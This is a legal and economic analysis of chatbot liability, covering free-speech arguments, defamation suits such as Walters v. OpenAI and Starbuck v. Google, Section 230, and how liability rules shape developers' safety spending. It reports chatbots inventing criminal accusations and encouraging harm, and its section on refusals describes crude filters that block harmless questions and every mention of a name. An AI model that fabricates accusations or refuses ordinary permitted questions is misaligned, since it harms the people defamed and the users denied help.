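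TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) notes that the Supreme Court has often faced disturbing speech, including Maoist propaganda and foul language, and argues that one can acknowledge a tragedy without giving up the principle of free speech.

A developer that claims a chatbot's output as its own expression will struggle to argue that a statement was not its own if someone later sues over a false answer. Relying on readers' rights avoids this problem, which may be why Character Technologies emphasised them.

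### The case against protection

Peter Salib argues in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) that when a model produces text, nobody with First Amendment rights is communicating. Developers build general models to say almost anything. A chatbot may write one user a speech in favour of a tax cut and another user a speech against it, and the developer doesn't foresee or endorse either speech.

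Mackenzie Austin and Max Levy reach a similar conclusion in *Speech Certainty* (2025), arguing that a speaker must know what they are saying when they say it. A newspaper editor knows what is on the front page, but a developer learns what its chatbot told a user only afterwards, if at all. Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* (2026) cites a 2021 paper by AI researchers that describes a model's text as not "grounded in communicative intent".

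Austin and Levy's requirement is too strict as a general rule. Some composers have used dice or coins to choose notes, and a court would surely protect a performance of their music even though they did not know how it would sound. But those composers present the result as their own work, while OpenAI does not present each of ChatGPT's answers as its opinion. The sceptics therefore have the better argument about the developer's own rights in the case of a general chatbot.

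Those who deny that chatbot output is protected speech have a weaker answer to the argument based on readers' rights. They can point out that people wrote the pamphlets in *Lamont*, and that listeners' rights have usually depended on someone trying to tell the listeners something. They can add that a barometer also informs people, though nobody calls its reading speech. But a chatbot, unlike a barometer, can set out the arguments about rent control. A reader's interest in those arguments is much the same whether a columnist or a model wrote them, and a court would find it hard to explain why the government may suppress only the model's version.

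### What a damages award would restrict

Damages can restrict speech as effectively as a ban. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the Supreme Court overturned a libel award because the fear of such awards could silence people who criticise officials. Garcia also wanted a court order that would have fundamentally altered Character.AI's chatbots, according to AEI.

How much speech is restricted depends on what the company would have to change. Adding reporting buttons or age checks would not change the chatbot's words, although age checks may deter adults who want to remain anonymous. In 2023, the Los Angeles judge in the social media cases held that the First Amendment did not bar a negligence claim and let it proceed.

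A rule requiring a chatbot to stop a role-play when a child threatens suicide is a harder case, because it changes the output. The company can argue that the rule singles out speech on a particular subject. A plaintiff can respond that the child's condition triggers the rule, regardless of what opinion the chatbot was expressing.

### Exceptions that depend on intent

Threats and incitement, like defamation and fraud, are exceptions to the First Amendment. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), speech is incitement only if the speaker aims to produce imminent lawless action and the speech is likely to produce it. If a chatbot urges a man to attack his neighbour tonight, the model has no aims in the human sense, and its developer did not have this man in mind. If courts apply the test literally, the chatbot will have more protection than a person who says the same thing. That would be a strange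 result for people who argue that AI output should be treated like other speech. Ayres and Balkin's proposal to judge software by objective standards would avoid it.

The law on encouraging suicide is unsettled even for human speakers. William Melchert-Dinkel, a former nurse in Minnesota, posed online as a suicidal young woman and urged strangers to kill themselves. The state's Supreme Court held in 2014 that Minnesota could punish people for assisting a suicide, even through words, but not for encouraging or advising one. In 2019, Massachusetts' highest court upheld Michelle Carter's manslaughter conviction for pressing her boyfriend to go through with his suicide. A company could cite the Minnesota decision if its chatbot had spoken approvingly of suicide, but it would have a harder time if the chatbot had given instructions.

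In cases about violence, plaintiffs can cite *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), in which a federal appeals court allowed a suit against the publisher of a manual for contract killers after a reader used it to murder three people. But the publisher had conceded, for the sake of argument, that it intended to help criminals, and OpenAI will not concede that. Garcia's complaint about sexual conversations had stronger legal support, because the Supreme Court has since 1968 allowed states to keep from minors some sexual material that adults may see.

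### Testing the arguments on particular outputs

Suppose a church trains a chatbot on its teachings, checks thousands of answers and corrects those that depart from its doctrine. If a state forbids the chatbot to call gambling a sin, the state is restricting the church's own message. Austin and Levy's rule would deny the church protection as a speaker because it doesn't know each sentence in advance, which seems wrong. Barrett's reasoning works better here, because the chatbot carries out a choice that people made. But if the chatbot told a diabetic to stop taking insulin, contrary to everything the church teaches, the church could not easily claim that answer as its message.

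If a woman asks a general chatbot for a poem about her brother's suicide, she is using it to express something of her own, and a law against chatbots writing about suicide would restrict what she can say as well as what she can read. If a 14-year-old boy who has just told the chatbot that he plans to die tonight asks for the same poem, it might produce identical words. A jury could find the company careless for ignoring what the boy had said, even if it found nothing wrong with the poem. The danger for free speech is that a company afraid of liability in cases like the boy's may also refuse the woman's request.

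The view that chatbot output is not speech is hardest to defend when a state orders every chatbot to praise the governor, because under that view the order looks like ordinary product regulation. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* raises a similar worry about governments dictating chatbots' political content. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, argues that treating output as speech is clearly better than letting the government decide what AI may say.

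A court could strike down the order and still allow a claim like Garcia's, even if it treats the output as speech in both cases. The order imposes a political opinion on everyone, while a negligence rule requires care towards a suicidal child whatever the chatbot's opinions are. Users' rights are a weaker basis for distinguishing the two. The order might violate those rights whatever the status of the chatbot's words, but a company could also invoke them against a damages award.

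### Letting the duty of care do the work

In *AI, Free Speech, and Duty*, the law professor Jane Bambauer treats a chatbot's output as speech and connects its status to the duty of care in tort. This would let judges avoid an all-or-nothing ruling, because tort law already limits who has to be careful with words. The publisher of the mushroom guide, for example, owed its readers no duty of care, but a pharmacist owes one to a customer who asks a question, and the First Amendment does not ordinarily excuse a careless answer.

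A court would ask whether a chatbot is more like a book or an adviser. A pharmacy chain's chatbot that invites patients to ask about their own medicines is much like a pharmacist. ChatGPT is more like a book when it explains in general terms how ibuprofen works, but it becomes more like an adviser once it tailors its answer to the prescriptions a user has described.

A duty of care can vary with what the company knew about the user, whereas a ruling on whether output is speech would apply to all of it, including recipes and poems. Using a duty of care also fits *Watters* and *James*, where the appeals courts relied on tort law. Companies would still need the First Amendment to challenge a state-imposed duty to prevent any reply that might upset someone, or an order to praise the governor.

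### The defence in the Florida State suit

No published ruling since *Garcia* appears to have accepted or rejected the First Amendment defence for a chatbot's output. The suit against OpenAI over the Florida State University shooting may lead to one. In October 2026, the widow suing the company told the federal court that it cannot use the First Amendment to shield its conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

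That reply is weakest for her claim about the information ChatGPT gave the gunman, because OpenAI can argue that she is suing over speech, much as the families in *James* did. The First Amendment helps the company much less against her claim that it failed to respond to his messages, because that claim is not about anything ChatGPT said.

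## False statements about people and the question of who published them

Defamation law already covers harm done by words, so someone whom a chatbot falsely accuses of a crime does not have to argue that the chatbot is a product. They have to show that the company published a false and damaging statement of fact about them, that it was at fault and, usually, that the statement harmed them. In the United States, the company may have a defence under Section 230, which depends on whether someone else provided the information.

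### Publication, fault and damage

In defamation law, publishing a statement means communicating it to anyone other than the person it is about. Suppose a chatbot falsely says that a dentist has been convicted of fraud. The statement is published if a patient reads it, but not if the dentist asked about herself and nobody else saw the answer. Many people discover a chatbot's false statements about them by asking about themselves, and the company's logs may be the only record of who else received those statements.

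The fault that a claimant must prove depends on who the claimant is. In the United States, a private person generally has to prove at least negligence. Under *New York Times v. Sullivan* and the cases that followed it, a public figure must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The term does not refer to spite. Recklessness requires more than carelessness, because the publisher must have seriously doubted that the statement was true and published it anyway.

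Damage can be lost business, a worse reputation or distress. Some states presume damage when someone is accused of something grave enough, such as a serious crime. But if the statement is about a matter of public concern, the Supreme Court allows presumed or punitive damages only on proof of actual malice.

### Knowing falsehood when nobody read the sentence

The actual malice test depends on the publisher's state of mind. An editor who prints that a dentist has a criminal conviction either believes it or doubts it. With a language model, one user may get the answer that the dentist has a clean record and another that she went to prison, depending on how they phrased the question, so it is hard to say which the model "believes". Even if researchers found something like a belief inside the model, it would not be the belief of anyone at the company.

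The company's employees do have beliefs, but they never saw the sentence. They know that the chatbot sometimes makes things up, which developers call hallucination, but that is different from knowing that this particular answer is false. Similarly, a newspaper editor knows that the paper will print mistakes this year without knowing which statements will be wrong. Courts also require a plaintiff suing an organisation to prove actual malice in the people responsible for the publication. For a chatbot, those might be the people who trained the model, those who maintain its filters or those who answer complaints.

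Judging software by objective standards, as Ayres and Balkin propose, would avoid the problem in a negligence case. It would not help a public figure much, because the Supreme Court's test depends on the defendant's actual state of mind, and state courts cannot replace that test. A public figure's most practical course is to identify when someone at the company learned that the statement was false.

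### *Walters v. OpenAI*

Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia who campaigns for gun rights, could not point to any such moment. In May 2023 Fred Riehl, the editor of a pro-gun website, used ChatGPT to research a lawsuit by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, against Washington state's attorney general. ChatGPT accurately summarised the passages he pasted in. He then gave it a link to the complaint and asked for a summary of the accusations.

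The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Lets First AI Libel Case Go Forward* reproduces ChatGPT's reply, which said that the foundation's founder was suing Walters for embezzling money and manipulating bank statements to hide it. ChatGPT described Walters as the foundation's treasurer and chief financial officer, but he had never held either post and had no part in the lawsuit. When Riehl asked for the paragraph about Walters and then for the whole complaint, ChatGPT invented both, including the case number.

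Judge Tracie Cason of the Gwinnett County Superior Court denied OpenAI's motion to dismiss the case in January 2024 and gave no reasons. On 19 May 2025, after considering the evidence, she granted OpenAI summary judgment. Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* describes three independent reasons for that ruling.

She first held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. According to AEI, ChatGPT had told him that it could not open the link and had no information from the period when the complaint was filed. He had also seen OpenAI's general warnings and had received "flat-out fictional responses" before. Within about 90 minutes he knew that the accusation was false. Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response* (2025) presents this as a failure to prove publication, but the passages it quotes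 from the order concern the meaning of the words. Publication requires only one recipient, and Riehl did receive the statement.

Walters had compared OpenAI to a gossip who begins, "Now this may not be true, but…." The comparison is a strong one, because the law does not excuse people for repeating a damaging rumour just because they call it a rumour. Cason's ruling is easier to defend on the basis of what Riehl knew. He sat on the foundation's board, and ChatGPT had just told him that it could not read the document it then summarised. An employer who asks a chatbot about a job applicant and gets a confident answer is in a different position, even if the screen shows the same disclaimers. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, observes that if disclaimers alone can defeat liability, there is little point in bringing these suits.

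Cason also found no fault. Walters argued that it was negligent to release a chatbot known to make things up. She answered that this "would impose a standard of strict liability, not negligence", because no amount of care would satisfy it. Walters had to show what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done, but he offered no evidence of it. OpenAI's expert testified that the company's efforts to reduce hallucination led the industry, and Walters called no one to contradict him. Cason concluded that those efforts, along with the repeated warnings, amounted to reasonable care. That also ruled out actual malice, which Walters had to prove because she classed him as a public figure. By his own account, his programme reaches 1.2 million people every 15 minutes.

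The finding of reasonable care is weaker than it looks because only one side produced evidence for it. Goldman adds on his blog that a company as large as OpenAI more or less sets the industry standard by which a court judges it. A better-prepared plaintiff could have proposed a specific precaution. For example, an expert might have testified that ChatGPT should have stopped after responding that it could not open the link, instead of writing a summary.

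Finally, Walters could not get compensation because he admitted under questioning that he had suffered no actual damage. He could not get punitive damages either, because he had never asked OpenAI for a correction or retraction, according to the ABA Journal.

### A solar company with cancelled contracts

Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, alleges that it suffered losses, which Walters had not. Late in 2024, its sales staff noticed customers cancelling. Former customers said they had read in Google search results that the company had settled a lawsuit by the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*. No government had ever sued the company. The complaint alleges that Google's AI overview cited numerous sources for the accusation, but none of them contained it.

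The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) describes Wolf River's case as considerably stronger than earlier ones because the company alleges financial losses and appears to be a private figure, so it may need to prove only negligence. One customer allegedly cancelled a $150,000 contract even after the chief executive assured them that the claims were false. Wolf River put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million and later estimated total damages at between $110 million and $210 million.

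The only reported ruling so far concerns which court will hear the case. In March 2025, Google received the complaint with a letter stating the $24.7 million figure. It then had 30 days to move the case to federal court but did not do so until June, so Judge Jeffrey Bryan sent the case back to Minnesota's state courts on 9 January 2026. He did not consider whether the overview was defamatory. Wolf River will still have to prove that each customer left because of the overview and not for another reason, such as solar panels becoming a worse deal.

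### *Starbuck v. Google* and the letters to the legal department

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist and filmmaker, must prove actual malice because both sides accept for now that he is a public figure. He complains of 22 outputs from Google's AI between 14 August and 17 October 2025, which allegedly included statements that he had raped a minor, taken part in the attack on the US Capitol, stalked an ex-wife who does not exist and shot a man in the leg. Google does not claim that any of these statements are true.

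On 24 July 2026 the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026). Judge Meghan Adams applied Delaware's pleading standard, which is easier to meet than the federal one because the plaintiff only has to show that they could conceivably win. Google assumed, for the purposes of its motion, that an AI output can be defamatory, so Adams did not decide that question.

Two theories of fault survived. One is that Google deliberately built its AI to defame people whose politics its executives dislike. Starbuck's main support for this is the AI's own output, which described a "deliberate, engineered bias". Adams called the theory sensational but would not discount the possibility that the software understood its own design. She gave similar credit to an output stating that the AI had given 2,843,917 users falsehoods about Starbuck, and inferred from it that someone other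 than Starbuck had received them.

The chatbot's two "admissions" are very poor evidence. A chatbot has no dependable knowledge of why its developer trained it as it did, and the wording of a question can steer its answer. Starbuck's whole case is that this chatbot invents things about him. Google's logs and engineers can settle both points once the parties exchange evidence, and I expect neither admission to count for much after that.

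The theory based on notice is much stronger. Starbuck wrote to Google on 31 July and 12 August 2025, and its legal department received both letters. The earliest output in the suit came two days after the second letter. If the letters identified the accusations, and the people responsible for the AI's outputs read them and did nothing when they could have acted, then someone at Google knew that the AI was spreading specific falsehoods about Starbuck. Google objected that the letters had gone to lawyers, not engineers. Adams was not convinced that this put the letters outside the responsible group, because managing such a system is a team effort.

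Whether the letters alerted Google to the false statements depends on what they said, and neither side has shown them to the court. If they complained only that the AI called Starbuck a rapist, Google would not have learned from them that the AI was about to say he had shot someone. His complaints on social media in 2023 and 2024 have the same problem, because they followed false statements by Bard, an earlier Google chatbot, linking him to a white supremacist. Adams still considered those posts, because Google had merged Bard into its successor, Gemini, and the two might share a flaw. Starbuck is not suing over Bard's statements, although Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that he is.

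Google relied heavily on *Walters*. Judge Adams replied that Judge Cason had ruled after seeing evidence of the warnings Riehl received, whereas Adams had no record of what Google's users saw. She postponed deciding what effect disclaimers have. She also noted that Delaware does not require proof that a reader believed the statement, so part of the reasoning that helped OpenAI does not apply. Walters had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known the answer to Riehl would probably be false, while Starbuck alleges that he warned Google in advance.

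### German courts and the duty to stop

Notice also mattered in Munich, where the court ordered Google in May 2026 to stop repeating false claims about two publishing companies. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, calls the falsehood ordinary but the theory of liability highly unusual. German law lets people demand that whoever unlawfully interferes with their rights stop doing so, even without fault. Because the publishers sought an order rather than money, the court did not have to determine what anyone at Google knew.

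Germany's Federal Court of Justice has long held that search engines need not check the pages they link to and must act only once someone alerts them to an obvious violation. LG München I refused to extend that rule to AI overviews, because Google can compare an overview with the pages it draws on without contacting anybody. The court added that the people described could not sue the websites, which had never made the accusation, so they might have no remedy if Google were responsible only for obvious violations.

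The court was willing to consider that Google's duty to check might begin only when someone complains, but it did not have to decide this because the publishers had complained by email on 2 February 2026. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and directed the publishers to an online form. They filled it in, and three weeks later Google asked for more information.

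German law also helped the publishers by requiring Google to prove the factual claims most damaging to their reputation, such as that they demanded payment from customers who had already paid. Anonymous customer reviews were not enough. In the United States, the plaintiff usually has to prove falsity when the subject is of public concern. The Munich publishers lost on two points. The claim that they worked with a debt-collection firm was not damaging enough to shift the burden to Google, and they had not shown that it was false. The court also refused to ban a claim that they sold subscriptions by dubious means and ran debt collection, because it found no such statement in either overview.

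The Hamburg Regional Court had issued a similar interim order in September 2025 against xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok. Grok had posted on the social network X that Campact, a German campaigning organisation, received taxpayers' money, which Campact denied. The judges attributed the post to xAI because it appeared on Grok's own account.

A Berlin court took a different view four days after the Munich judgment. It held that users understand AI search summaries as drawn from other people's websites, and declined to treat the summaries as the operator's own commercial communication. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) favours the Berlin approach and warns that Munich's could lead companies to block too much. But the Berlin claims concerned trademarks and unfair competition, so the two decisions do not directly conflict. Google has said it will appeal against the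 Munich ruling, according to ASIS International (2026).

### Section 230, step by step

Congress passed Section 230 partly in response to a 1995 New York decision that treated the online service Prodigy as the publisher of a user's post because it moderated its message boards. The statute protects a company if three things are true:

1. The company provides or uses an interactive computer service. A chatbot on a website almost certainly qualifies.
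2. The claim treats the company as the publisher or speaker of the information. A defamation claim always does.
3. Somebody else provided the information.

The third condition is the hard one for a chatbot company to meet. The statute defines a provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information, so a company that helped create the accusation has no protection for it, even if others helped too.

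A company could argue that its model only rearranges other people's words, because people wrote the training text, the user wrote the question, and the software calculated a continuation from the two. Courts have protected automated processing before. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), a man sued after Google's search results ran his name together with words about indecency with a child from a different case listed on the same page. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 protected Google, because shortening and reformatting someone else's text did not make Google its author.

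A language model composes sentences that nobody wrote before, even though it learned the words from others, as every novelist does. To decide whether Section 230 protects a company, the federal appeals court for the western states asks whether the company materially contributed to what makes the content unlawful, a test from a 2008 case about the flat-sharing site Roommates.com. In *Walters* the unlawful part, if there was one, was the accusation of embezzlement, and ChatGPT supplied all of it. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated text falls outside the statute because it goes beyond selecting or digesting other people's content, but the Court decided the case without ruling on that question. Two of the law's sponsors, Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, have also said that it does not cover generative AI. Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026),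 a discussion with the law professor Eugene Volokh, takes the same position.

However, the difference between passing on a statement and composing one is a matter of degree. There is no settled authority yet, so the table shows how I think the test would apply.

| What the chatbot does | Who provided the accusation | Protection under Section 230 |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes a false blog post and names the blog | The blogger | Likely |
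| Accurately summarises a false newspaper article | The newspaper, though the model chose the words | Arguable |
| Polishes a user's own accusation against a neighbour | The user, except for any details the model adds | Likely for the user's part |
| Combines true facts about two people with similar names | The model, which made the false connection | Unlikely |
| Invents the accusation and a source for it | The model | Very unlikely |

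The fourth row describes an actual dispute, in which aerospace educator Jeffery Battle sued Microsoft because its Bing search engine had merged him with Jeffrey Battle, who had pleaded guilty to conspiring to wage war against the United States. Bing's answer gave accurate facts about each man but falsely presented them as facts about one person. Browning (2026) includes the case in a survey of AI defamation suits. It went to private arbitration and produced no public ruling on Section 230.

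Companies seem to doubt the Section 230 defence. Google contested publication, actual malice and damages in its *Starbuck* motion but did not invoke Section 230, and OpenAI did not rely on it in *Walters*. The closest guidance comes from cases about advertising. In 2024 a federal judge in California refused to dismiss a suit against Meta by Andrew Forrest, an Australian mining billionaire whose face appeared in fraudulent investment advertisements on Facebook. Forrest alleged that Meta's tools had helped to assemble the advertisements, and the judge held that Meta had not yet shown that the fraudsters alone had created them.

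### Another's information or the company's own speech

Plaintiffs often argue that a company must choose between First Amendment and Section 230 protection for an output. They say the First Amendment may protect the output only if it is the company's own expression, and Section 230 only if it is someone else's information.

Plaintiffs' best authority is *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024). Nylah Anderson, who was ten, died after trying a choking challenge that TikTok's algorithm had recommended to her. A federal appeals court in Philadelphia revived her mother's lawsuit. The judges reasoned that the Supreme Court, in *Moody v. NetChoice*, had just treated a platform's selection of posts as the platform's own expression, and that Section 230 protects platforms only for other people's expression.

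The reasoning is incomplete when applied to feeds. TikTok chose to recommend the video, but someone else made it. Publishers select other people's work, and Section 230 protects companies from being treated as publishers. A feed can therefore contain both the platform's expression, in the selection, and other people's information, in the videos.

A chatbot's answer is harder to divide in this way, because the company can't point to a separate video. If OpenAI told a court that a false accusation was its own protected expression, it would more or less concede that it had helped to create the accusation. Relying on users' rights, as Character Technologies did, avoids that concession but still doesn't resolve whether the company helped to create the statement, which is the question under Section 230.

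A chatbot company that loses the free-speech defence does not automatically gain the defence that the statement was someone else's, and it could lose both. In August 2026, Judge Edward Davila refused to block California's parental-consent law for algorithmic feeds and denied First Amendment protection to predictive algorithms. His order did not treat users' posts as the platforms' own statements, and it is hard to reconcile with *Anderson*, which depends on a feed being the platform's own speech. The Munich ruling came close to rejecting both defences. The judges held that the overview was Google's own statement, but gave Google's freedom of opinion little weight because an algorithm rather than a person had produced the opinion.

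### Notice and blocking, or a defective design

*Large Libel Models?* (Volokh, 2023) proposes a rule based on notice. Once someone tells a company that its chatbot is making a specific false accusation, the company should take reasonable steps to block it. If the company does nothing and the chatbot repeats the accusation, then under the rule the company has published it with knowledge or reckless disregard of its falsity, and even a public figure can satisfy *Sullivan*. Because a chatbot has no state of mind to judge, the rule relies on the knowledge of a person who has read the complaint. Starbuck's letters are an early test of this rule.

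A company can block specific words more easily than it can block an accusation. A model can phrase the claim that a dentist defrauded her patients in many ways, and a filter that catches all of them may also block true statements about her. In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT stopped mid-response whenever it was about to print certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue because ChatGPT said he had gone to prison for bribery, when he had in fact exposed the bribery. Blocking the name protected him, but it also blocked answers that named anyone else called Brian Hood. A dentist who did commit fraud could also complain, and the company has no reporters to investigate the complaint. Volokh's rule works best where the chatbot cites a source or a quotation, because the company can check whether it exists.

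Media law scholar Nina Brown argues in *Bots Behaving Badly* (2023) that defamation's fault requirements fit chatbots badly and that courts should instead apply product liability, asking whether the design was defective. The dentist would try to prove that a feasible change, such as checking accusations of crime against a source before displaying them, would have prevented the false answer at a reasonable cost. The dentist would not have to show that the model held a belief or that an employee was at fault. She could also claim for harm that occurred before she discovered the falsehood and complained.

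But the constitutional limits still apply when a plaintiff changes the name of the claim. In *Hustler v. Falwell* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a public figure could not avoid the actual malice rule by suing for emotional distress over a parody. A court would probably apply the same reasoning to Starbuck if he sued over a defective design. Product liability also mainly compensates for physical injury and property damage, whereas the dentist's harm is lost patients. Brown's approach may be more useful within an ordinary defamation claim by a private plaintiff. If Wolf River can show that Google could cheaply have compared each accusation with the pages it cited, it will have the evidence of negligence that Walters never produced.

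## What each classification gives developers reason to do

*Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), by the Harvard Law School economist Steven Shavell, set out the standard economic theory of how liability affects safety. A precaution is worth taking if it costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent. If a $1 million test lowers the chance of a $100 million disaster from 3 per cent to 1 per cent, it prevents $2 million of expected harm, so it is worth running. American judges know this comparison from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), in which Judge Learned Hand used it to decide whether the owner of a runaway barge had been careless.

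A strictly liable company pays for the harm even if it was careful, so it has reason to take every precaution that saves it more than it costs. Under negligence, a court weighs the cost of a precaution against the harm it would prevent, and the company pays only if it left out one that the court considers reasonable. The two rules would lead to the same precautions if the court knew everything the company knows.

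Strict liability and negligence would still differ in how much risky activity companies undertake. A careful company that is liable only for negligence pays nothing for the harm that remains, so it has no financial reason to consider whether to offer the product at all. Suppose a companion feature for teenagers earns $25 million a year and leads to three deaths a year, even with every precaution a court would require. If each death costs $10 million in damages, a strictly liable company would withdraw the feature. A company liable only for negligence would keep it, unless a court was willing to find that offering it was itself negligent.

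### Two precautions under four rules

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer is considering two precautions:

- Safeguard A is a detector that interrupts dangerous conversations. It costs $60 million and prevents 15 deaths. An expert witness could demonstrate it, so a court would notice if it was missing.
- Research B is a study of why the model's replies get worse in long conversations. It costs $30 million and prevents 4 deaths. A court would not know to demand it, because nobody knows what the study will find until someone has done it.

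If each death is valued at $10 million, A prevents $150 million of harm and B prevents $40 million, so society gains from both. For now, the table assumes that everyone with a valid claim sues and wins.

| Rule | Damages the developer avoids through A (cost $60 million) | Damages it avoids through B (cost $30 million) | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict product liability | $150 million | $40 million | A and B |
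| Negligence | $150 million | Nothing | A only |
| Speech immunity | Nothing | Nothing | Neither |
| Liability for the deployer only | Nothing | Nothing | Neither, unless deployers pay for A |

B drops out under negligence because a developer that has installed A counts as careful, and the four remaining deaths then cost it nothing.

If only deployers are liable, they have reason to pay more for a safer model. A pharmacy chain can test whether a detector works before it signs a contract, so the developer might recover the detector's cost through higher fees. But nobody pays for a safety measure whose value the chain can't judge. This problem does not arise for ChatGPT, because OpenAI is both developer and deployer.

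A developer immune from lawsuits still has some reason to be careful, because bad publicity about its chatbot can drive away customers and staff. If each death cost it $5 million through such losses, A would save it $75 million and be worth buying, but B would save it only $20 million.

### When most victims never win

Many people with good claims never sue, and others can't prove causation. If a harmed person (or their family) has a 30 per cent chance of suing and winning, A saves a strictly liable developer only $45 million in expected damages, and B saves $12 million. Each costs more than it saves, so the developer does neither.

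The result under negligence is the same. The developer knows a court would call it careless for leaving out A, but occasionally paying damages is cheaper than installing A. Even if courts made it pay for all 19 deaths, it would expect to pay $57 million. Deployers would pay at most $45 million extra for a model with A, so deployer liability doesn't get A installed either. Under all four rules, the developer now saves $90 million and 19 people die, the same result as under immunity.

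A strictly liable developer would install safety measure A if victims had more than a 40 per cent chance of winning in court, and would fund safety measure B if they had more than a 75 per cent chance. The rules on evidence and causation may therefore affect safety spending as much as whether courts classify chatbot outputs as products or speech.

In *Punitive Damages* (1998), A. Mitchell Polinsky and Shavell proposed setting damages at the harm divided by the chance that the company has to pay for it. Each successful family would receive about $33 million instead of $10 million, and the developer would again face the full cost of the harm. It would then choose both precautions under strict liability and A alone under negligence. But American courts generally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and do not award them just because most victims of an ordinary defect never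 sue.

### The work each label favours

**Product.** American law on design defects falls somewhere between the first two rows of the table. Where a plaintiff has to identify a reasonable alternative design, an unfinished study doesn't qualify, so nominally strict product liability gives a developer little more reason to fund B than negligence does. The consumer-expectations test is closer to the first row, because jurors can find a chatbot defective without knowing what research would have fixed the defect.

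A developer facing product claims has most reason to pay for work that it can measure and later show to a jury, such as detectors with known error rates, comparisons of a model before and after a change, and dated records of who approved a release and why. Open-ended research is less attractive, partly because competitors can freely use any successful method the developer publishes, and the next plaintiff can cite that method as the feasible alternative the developer should have adopted sooner.

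**Publisher.** A company that is liable for false statements mainly after someone complains will invest in handling complaints, blocking specific accusations and checking citations. It has much less reason to study why its model invents accusations. It may also have reason to make complaining difficult, because if a complaint never reaches the right person, nobody at the company learns that the statement is false. *Walters* suggests that a company sued by a private individual may avoid liability if its precautions match those of the rest of the industry.

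**Agent.** In the example, if a careful human would not have given the same replies, a company liable as the chatbot's principal would pay for all 19 deaths, however well it had supervised the chatbot. This resembles strict liability, but it would usually fall on the deployer, which cannot carry out B.

The deployer can reduce its legal exposure by narrowing the task, giving clearer instructions and requiring a person to approve risky steps. Yao proposes a similar standard for developers, the "Reasonable Agent". The AI agent would check its steps against the limits on its task, make clear what it does not know, confirm its course with the user and keep a log. In California, AB 316 makes such controls more useful however courts classify the output, because a defendant can't use the AI's autonomy as a defense. The controls help less with a chatbot that only talks, where supervision largely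 means having staff or software read people's conversations.

If courts treated chatbot outputs as **protected speech** and gave developers full immunity, developers would have reason to do only the alignment work that customers, staff and regulators demand. If immunity were partial, covering a chatbot's words but not its other features, a developer would have reason to improve its age checks and reporting buttons while leaving its replies unchanged, even if the replies were what hurt people.

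### Refusals that nobody sues over

Courts hold developers liable for harmful answers but hardly ever for withholding useful ones. If a chatbot refuses to tell a nurse what dose of paracetamol is dangerous, the nurse is worse off but ordinarily has no legal claim.

A crude filter might prevent one death a year, a benefit valued at $10 million, but block 5 million harmless questions. If each answer was worth $3 to the person asking, users would lose $15 million. The developer might lose only $1 million if few users cancelled their subscriptions. A strictly liable developer would install the filter to avoid paying for the death, although the filter does more harm than good. Under negligence, a court that weighed the harm and benefit correctly would not require the filter, but a developer unsure what courts will require may install it to be safe.

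The problem remains even when plaintiffs are unlikely to win. With a 30 per cent chance of having to pay, the filter still saves the developer $3 million and costs $1 million, while Safeguard A no longer saves as much as it costs. Weak enforcement can therefore lead a developer to adopt cheap, blunt measures but not expensive, precise ones. Competition is the main check, since the nurse can switch to another chatbot, but it works poorly if every developer faces the same lawsuits and installs the same filter.

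### Harms larger than the company

A company can't pay more than it has. Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in a 1986 article. Consider a developer with $50 billion in assets and a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the developer can lose at most $50 billion, so its expected loss is $50 million. It will not spend $200 million to remove the risk, even though doing so would prevent five times that much expected harm.

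Whether a court calls the model a product or an agent, liability gives the developer little reason to prevent harm beyond what it could pay for. Compulsory insurance would help up to the policy limit, because the insurer would charge more for a riskier model. It would not help with a disaster that bankrupted the insurer too, or one that left nobody to sue.

### Testing that becomes evidence

A developer has to find a danger before fixing it, but plaintiffs can then demand the test results and use them to show that the developer knew about the danger. That knowledge can support a claim for punitive damages, and it can establish actual malice in a defamation case.

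This can discourage testing. In another invented example, a developer thinks there is a one-in-five chance that its model has a flaw that would kill five people, a loss of $50 million. Testing for the flaw costs $2 million and repairing it costs $25 million.

- If the developer does not test, victims have a 30 per cent chance of winning, so the flaw would cost it $15 million in expected damages. Multiplied by the one-in-five chance that the flaw exists, that is $3 million.
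- If it tests and finds the flaw, it has to repair it, because a jury would punish it severely for knowingly leaving it in place. Its expected cost is $2 million for the test plus one-fifth of $25 million, or $7 million.

The developer saves $4 million by not testing the model. But the expected harm from the untested model is $10 million, so society would be better off if the developer tested it.

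A developer that honestly makes Shavell's comparison may also be worse off in court for having written it down. In *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?* (2000), the economist W. Kip Viscusi gave mock jurors cases about carmakers that had weighed the cost of a safety improvement against the lives it would save. Doing the analysis did not protect the companies, and placing a higher value on a life tended to increase the punitive award.

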